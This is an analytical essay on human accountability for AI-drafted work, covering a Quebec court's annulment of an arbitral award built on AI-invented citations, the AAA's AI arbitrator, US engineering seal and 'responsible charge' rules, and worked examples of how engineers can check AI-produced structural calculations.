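A ruling contains reasons as well as a result, and an AI system can now write both. On one view, only the quality of the written reasons matters, because the losing party can read them and an appeal court can test them, whoever wrote the first draft. On the other view, a ruling has authority only if the judge reached the result by thinking the case through herself.

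A court in Quebec faced this question in April 2026, in the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). An arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose, had rejected a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it had missed a 90-day deadline, but AI had invented every legal authority he cited. The court annulled his decision and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains.

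Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court annulled the arbitrator's decision because he had delegated his reasoning, even though it agreed with him on the main legal point, that the 90-day deadline was valid. The parties were entitled to a decision from the person they had chosen, and the court held that a decision's legitimacy rests on the decision-maker's own reasoning, not on a justification from elsewhere.

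The case doesn't fully settle the question, because the written reasons were also bad. They cited invented authorities, which left the losing party nothing to understand or challenge, so someone who cares only about the written reasons would have annulled the decision too. A harder case would be one where an arbitrator signs an AI draft without reading it, but the draft cites real authorities and argues soundly from them.

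The best argument against accepting a decision whose reasons were written by a language model is that the model can write a persuasive ruling for either side. When a judge has to write her own reasons, she sometimes finds that she can't justify the result she intended, and changes it. If a model supplies good reasons for whatever result she chooses, the reasons no longer show that anyone tested the result.

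But human judges don't always decide for the reasons they give. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on American trademark rulings in which judges claimed to weigh up to 13 factors, though two seemed to determine the outcome. Other researchers found that judges setting bail said they considered many facts but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Many rulings would lack authority if a ruling had it only when the stated reasons produced the decision.

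A more workable standard requires the judge to check the reasons and be willing to decide the other way if they fail. The Quebec court took a position close to this. According to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026), it limited annulment to cases where the reasoning came from AI and the arbitrator had not effectively verified it. An arbitrator may therefore use an AI draft if he really examines it.

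The losing party will rarely be able to prove that an arbitrator didn't decide the case himself. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that an arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. His evidence was that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and issued a 29-page decision soon after the final written arguments. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* reports that the federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered whether this evidence was enough. Invented citations made the Quebec arbitrator's failure easy to prove, but better AI will produce fewer of them.

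### An arbitrator who reviews an AI draft

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, offers this kind of review as a service. In November 2025, it began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service handles two-party disputes that need no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it.

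The association describes the process in a fact sheet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025). The parties submit their claims and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Each party checks that the summary is accurate. The AI, which the AAA trained on its past construction awards, then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues it as her own. The AAA holds her responsible for finding and correcting any mistakes.

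It makes sense to have the parties check the summary, because they know the facts. A builder will notice if the AI has confused the date he finished the roof with the date he sent the bill. But the parties don't see the draft decision, so they can't point out a mistake in its reasoning before it binds them. Under several of the AAA's rules, an arbitrator can afterwards correct only slips such as typing or arithmetic errors. The human arbitrator is therefore the main safeguard against bad reasoning, and because she sees only documents, she has little information that the AI lacks.

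The AAA reports that early testing showed cost savings of at least 35% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. These figures don't come from completed disputes. The service had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The figures also don't measure how often arbitrators change the AI's result or whether their changes improve it.

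The AAA's customers agree to arbitration knowing that an AI will write the first draft, so one of the Quebec court's objections doesn't apply to them. The parties in the Quebec case had chosen a person and got a machine's reasoning without knowing it. A criminal defendant has no such choice, so a court couldn't use consent to defend the same arrangement. The AAA's customers have also consented only to what the AAA promises, which includes a real review by the human arbitrator.

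The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could test whether its arbitrators, rather than the AI, decide cases by giving the same closed case files to three groups of arbitrators. One group would decide without a draft, another would get the AI's draft, and the third would get an equally polished draft in favour of the other party. If most arbitrators in the second and third groups signed whichever draft they received, the AI would be deciding the cases. If the three groups mostly reached the same results, the parties would have good evidence that a person had judged their dispute.

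## Engineers who sign AI-assisted designs

The Quebec court did not rule out an arbitrator starting from an AI draft, provided he really examines it. Many American engineering rules are stricter. They forbid an engineer from putting her seal on a design unless she directed its preparation, even if she reads it carefully afterwards.

### What the seal certifies

Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes model legislation that states can adopt or alter. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) makes it unlawful to practise engineering without a licence, which usually requires an accredited degree, four years of work and two exams. Many engineers who design manufactured products don't need a licence, so the rules matter most for buildings, bridges and public works.

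NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require an engineer to put her seal, signature and the date on final drawings, calculations and reports. The seal certifies that she did the work herself or was in "responsible charge" of it, which the Model Law defines as direct control and personal supervision.

The Model Law's definition of the seal mentions only a symbol, an image or a list of information. In June 2026, NCEES (2026) published a committee's proposal to add that the seal represents the professional's "responsible control" of the document. The proposed wording doesn't explain how responsible control differs from responsible charge.

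States define responsible charge differently. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists tasks that show an engineer is in responsible charge, including choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to clients and correcting errors. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6703* requires independent control and judgment but excludes financial liability from the term's meaning. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility in its definition. An engineer in California could therefore be in responsible charge of a design even if her employer pays for its failure.

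### Whether reading a finished design is enough

The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) says its supervision rules exist to prevent "plan stamping", in which a licensed professional arrives at the end of a project just to seal the documents. Without such rules, an unlicensed designer could do all the work and pay an engineer to seal it.

A review at the end can also be unreliable even when it is honest. A finished drawing shows the size of a foundation but may not show what the designer assumed about the soil. Objecting also becomes more disruptive as a project goes on. An engineer who dislikes a column's position can have it changed on a sketch in the first week, but raising the same objection in the last week delays the building permit.

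The Model Rules set four conditions for responsible charge. The client must make the request to the engineer or her firm. The engineer must supervise the preparation of the documents and contribute to them before they are complete. She must review the final version. She must also have the authority to make any necessary changes, and she must make them.

An engineer who receives a finished AI design and reads it closely can meet the third condition and probably the fourth, but not the second. According to *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer must be active in the work from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after they are prepared isn't enough.

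The second condition is harder to apply when the engineer runs the AI herself. Suppose a program designs an office floor in 40 seconds. Nobody can supervise the program while it runs, but the engineer can choose the loads and column positions beforehand, then reject the first layout and ask for another. She has then contributed before the design was complete, much as she would when reviewing a junior engineer's drafts.

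This reading can reward the wrong behaviour, though. Suppose one engineer gives the program a single instruction, then recalculates every beam and connection in the result, while another gives it 20 instructions and accepts whatever comes back. The first protects the public much better, but the second was more involved in preparing the design, so a board that counted only involvement would discipline the first.

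The rules do make a few exceptions that let an engineer take over work she didn't direct, such as when the original engineer is unavailable or when she is adapting a standard design to a new site. Under the Model Rules, she must then perform all the professional services herself, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but she needn't redo the drafting. If a board applied the same standard to a finished AI design, she could keep the drawings but would have to redo the engineering, which would take up most of the time the AI had saved.

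Some states require less of the sealing engineer when another licensed professional did the original work. Utah's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows an engineer to seal a document that another licensed professional partly prepared if she identifies her portion and reviews it thoroughly. The Wisconsin Administrative Code (2025) has a similar provision for plans that already bear the seal of a professional from another state. Neither provision covers a design that only an AI prepared, because both require a licensed professional to have already taken charge of the work.

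### What the boards now require of engineers who use AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers may use it if they review the output for completeness and accuracy, work only in fields they already know, and protect clients' data. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate.

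North Carolina's licensing board has stricter rules. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI, supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, and keep records of both. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

How hard it is to meet this last requirement depends on what "output" means. Suppose an AI compares 10,000 layouts for a roof and picks the lightest. The engineer couldn't repeat that search by hand, but she could analyse the chosen roof with ordinary structural software. That analysis should be enough if the board wants to know whether the roof is safe, but few engineers could comply if it wants them to show that no lighter roof exists.

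In August 2025, NCEES adopted a national position that engineers should independently check AI results before using them and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them (*Manual of Policy and Position Statements*, 2025). The position doesn't define an independent check. Asking the same AI whether its answer is right looks like a check but may repeat the same mistake.

Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly and accepted full responsibility for the result. She also suggests that firms start with scheduling, summaries and other office work before using AI on sealed designs. This is a sensible way to learn how the tools behave, but correcting an AI's meeting notes gives engineers no practice in finding a load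 missing from a design.

### An ethics opinion on two AI drafts

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which *PE Matters* (2025) announced in September 2025. In the case, an environmental engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's work has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both jobs.

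The engineer checks the AI's draft report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. But he or she gives the AI-generated plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments for the site. The client then finds that some dimensions don't line up and that the plans omit safety features that local regulations require.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concludes that an engineer's use of AI for a report was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked the text well enough, but put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and left out technical citations. The engineer also used AI for plans, which was not wrong in itself, but acted unethically by sealing them without keeping responsible charge of the tool and its output.

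In both jobs, the engineer supplied the information, let the AI produce a draft and reviewed it afterwards. The board held that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control, so the depth of the review seems to have distinguished the two jobs. That reasoning appears to conflict with NSPE's position that review after preparation can't establish responsible charge. The best way to reconcile them is to treat choosing the inputs and refining the prompts as involvement, but the opinion doesn't settle how much involvement is enough.

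The board compares the AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and accept a design only once she understands it. The comparison is useful for assigning duties but less useful for finding mistakes. A supervisor knows which mistakes interns tend to make and can ask one how he got a number. An AI may produce professional-looking plans with an error that no intern would make, and its explanation of a number may not describe how it produced that number.

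The opinion's discussion says that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. But the opinion concludes that the engineer had no obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, although openness is preferable when AI plays a large part.

### What a one-minute check can find

An engineer can often check a design's numbers much faster than she could produce the design. Suppose an AI program designs a floor beam 8 m long, supported at each end. The floor puts 20 kN on each metre of the beam, roughly the weight of two tonnes. The beam must resist the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends it and is greatest in the middle.

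The total load is 160 kN, so each support pushes up with 80 kN. At the middle of the beam, 4 m from a support, that push produces a moment of 80 × 4 = 320 kNm. The load on that half of the beam is also 80 kN, and it acts on average 2 m from the middle, so it takes away 160 kNm. The maximum moment is therefore 160 kNm. For any uniformly loaded beam of this kind, the same reasoning gives

*M* = *wL*²/8

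where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the length.

If the program reports 80 kNm, an engineer who remembers the formula will see within a minute that the figure is half the correct value. She needs no information that the program lacked, so this is a contribution to correctness. The check is also easy to automate, because a simple program could apply the formula to every such beam in the building without errors from fatigue.

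Checking a few beams by hand is much weaker. Suppose 4 of a building's 200 beams are wrong and the engineer checks 5 at random. She has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. If the program had used the wrong formula for every beam, her first check would have exposed it. Spot checks are therefore good at finding a fault that affects the whole design, but they are likely to miss isolated errors unless the engineer has a good idea of where to look.

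Now suppose the program calculates the moment of 160 kNm correctly, but from the wrong load. It used 5 kN per square metre for an office floor and its contents. Each beam carries a strip 4 m wide, which gives 20 kN/m. But the tenant plans to fill the room with archive shelves, which raises the floor load to 7.5 kN per square metre. The true load on each beam is 30 kN/m, and the true moment is 240 kNm.

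The engineer's check gives 160 kNm again because she put the same wrong load into the formula. To catch the error she needs context, in this case how the tenant will use the room. She might get it by asking the tenant or noticing "records" on an architect's sketch. A program could ask the tenant too, but if nobody asks, the error won't show in the calculations.

### Two failures of computer analysis

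Engineers have relied on computers for decades. Two well-known failures, neither involving modern AI, show what a reviewer has to do when the computer is wrong.

A steel space frame, a three-dimensional grid of bars, supported the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut. Its engineers designed it with computer analysis that was advanced for the early 1970s. The roof collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people left a basketball game, and nobody was hurt.

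Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, concluded that the designers had overestimated how well the frame braced the bars in its top layer. Other investigators disagreed about what failed first. A slender bar under compression tends to buckle sideways, and the load it can bear falls with the square of the length between braces. If a computer model includes a brace at the middle of a bar but the real brace doesn't hold, the bar buckles at a quarter of the predicted load. An independent engineer could have caught this by checking the joint drawings to see whether each brace would hold and recalculating the buckling load by hand.

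While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors also reported that it was sagging too much. After workers raised it, it sagged about twice as much as the analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected.

A factor of two is well beyond the small differences that are normal. The sag of an ordinary elastic structure is proportional to the load and inversely proportional to the stiffness. If it sags twice as much as predicted, the load is twice the assumed value, the stiffness is half the assumed value, or both are wrong by smaller amounts. Any of these should have stopped the work until someone found the reason. The engineers had evidence from the site that their program lacked, but they trusted the program, as reviewers with automation bias do.

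Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a base of hollow concrete cells. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a test when a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank, but everyone aboard escaped. The total loss was around $700 million by common estimates.

The designers had used a finite-element model, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces between them. The pieces around some walls were too large and badly shaped, so the model understated the shear force there by nearly half. Shear is the force that pushes one part of a wall to slide past the next. The steel reinforcement where the walls met was also inadequate.

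A hand calculation could have exposed the error in the model. Suppose a wall spans 4 m between its supports and has water on one side, at a depth of 65 m. The pressure there is about 650 kN per square metre, so a strip of wall 1 m high bears 2,600 kN. To balance that load, there must be 1,300 kN of shear at each end. If the model gives 700 kN at each end, 1,200 kN of the load is unaccounted for. An engineer can spot this error without knowing anything about finite elements.

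Running the same model on another computer would have produced the same wrong answer. An independent check has to calculate the number by a different method, and it can be much cruder than the original analysis because it only has to reveal large errors. For Sleipner, the design documents contained everything the checker needed. At Hartford, the documents could have revealed the weak braces, but anyone who compared the real roof with the prediction could also have seen the sag.

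### Checks beyond the signing engineer

Engineering has several other protections against a bad design, and some of them don't depend on the signing engineer's judgment at all.

Building codes include a margin for error. American rules for steel buildings typically require engineers to multiply the load from people and contents by 1.6, and to count on only 90% of a beam's calculated bending strength. If the whole load on the floor beam comes from people and contents, a beam that only just meets the rules can carry about 1.78 times the bending moment in the design.

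That margin wouldn't have kept the beam with the arithmetic error from failing. That beam was sized for 80 kNm and could bear about 142 kNm, but the real moment is 160 kNm. The margin would probably keep the beam under the archive from failing, because that beam was sized for 160 kNm and could bear about 284 kNm, more than the 240 kNm it will face. But the archive uses up most of a margin meant for weak steel and unexpected loads, so the floor is less safe than the code intends.

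In a peer review, a second engineer examines the design. Connecticut law now requires an independent structural engineer to review the plans for very large buildings. Such a review is most valuable if the second engineer makes her own estimates before she sees the first engineer's results, which can anchor her. She also needs to be free to question the brief. If she takes the 20 kN/m as given, she will approve the archive floor too. Two engineers from separate firms may be less independent than they seem if they both rely on the same AI program.

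Physical tests provide evidence that reading a document can't. Builders crush concrete samples to measure their strength, and engineers can load a finished floor and measure how far it sags. Inspectors compare what the contractor built with the drawings. The two errors in the beam example show what each check can and can't find.

| Check | Moment is 160 kNm, not 80 | Load is 30 kN/m, not 20 |
|---|---|---|
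| Hand calculation using the design's own load | Finds it | Misses it |
| Second engineer with the same brief | Finds it | Misses it unless she asks how the tenant will use the room |
| Crushing or pulling samples of the material | Misses it | Misses it |
| Loading the finished floor to 20 kN/m | Finds it, perhaps by breaking the beam | Misses it |
| Visit after the tenant moves in | Misses it unless the floor visibly sags | May find it, because the shelves are there |

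Tests are most useful for mass-produced goods. A manufacturer can break ten prototypes of a bracket before selling a million copies, and may not need to know why the AI produced that shape. Most buildings are one of a kind, so engineers can't test a roof by loading it until it fails. Sleipner's test revealed the fault before a crew was living on the platform, but it destroyed the base. Hartford's frame in effect underwent a test when it first bore its own weight, but the engineers explained away the result.

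A contractor could make that harder by agreeing in advance that work stops if the measured sag is more than, say, 20% above the prediction. A sensor and a short program could enforce such a rule. Someone would still have to find out why the roof was sagging, and have the authority to change the design.

### How often engineers catch AI errors

There is little direct evidence on how well engineers review AI designs. The NSPE case sets out facts for ethical analysis and can't show how often engineers miss such errors. NCEES and the Texas and North Carolina boards tell engineers to check AI output, but their guidance cites no measurement of how many errors those checks catch.

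The experiments on physicians are a poor substitute for evidence about engineers. Unlike radiologists, engineers can check many of the AI's answers against equations, so they might correct a larger share of its errors. But equations reveal only some errors, and only if the engineer does the calculation. A design that omits a safety feature, as in the NSPE case, may still have every number correct.

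A useful experiment would give engineers AI-generated plans with wrong calculations, wrong assumptions about the site and missing parts. One group would get only the plans, another would also get the client's emails and photographs of the site, and a third would direct the AI from the start. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the emails and photographs help engineers find faults. Comparing the first and third would test the assumption behind responsible charge, that engineers who direct a design find more of its faults than those who only read it.

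Researchers should also count the sound designs that engineers change. These false overrides usually do less harm than in medicine, because an engineer who doubts a beam tends to make it bigger, which wastes steel but rarely endangers anyone. But a concrete beam with too much steel can fail suddenly when the concrete crushes, whereas one with less steel would sag and crack first, giving people time to get out.
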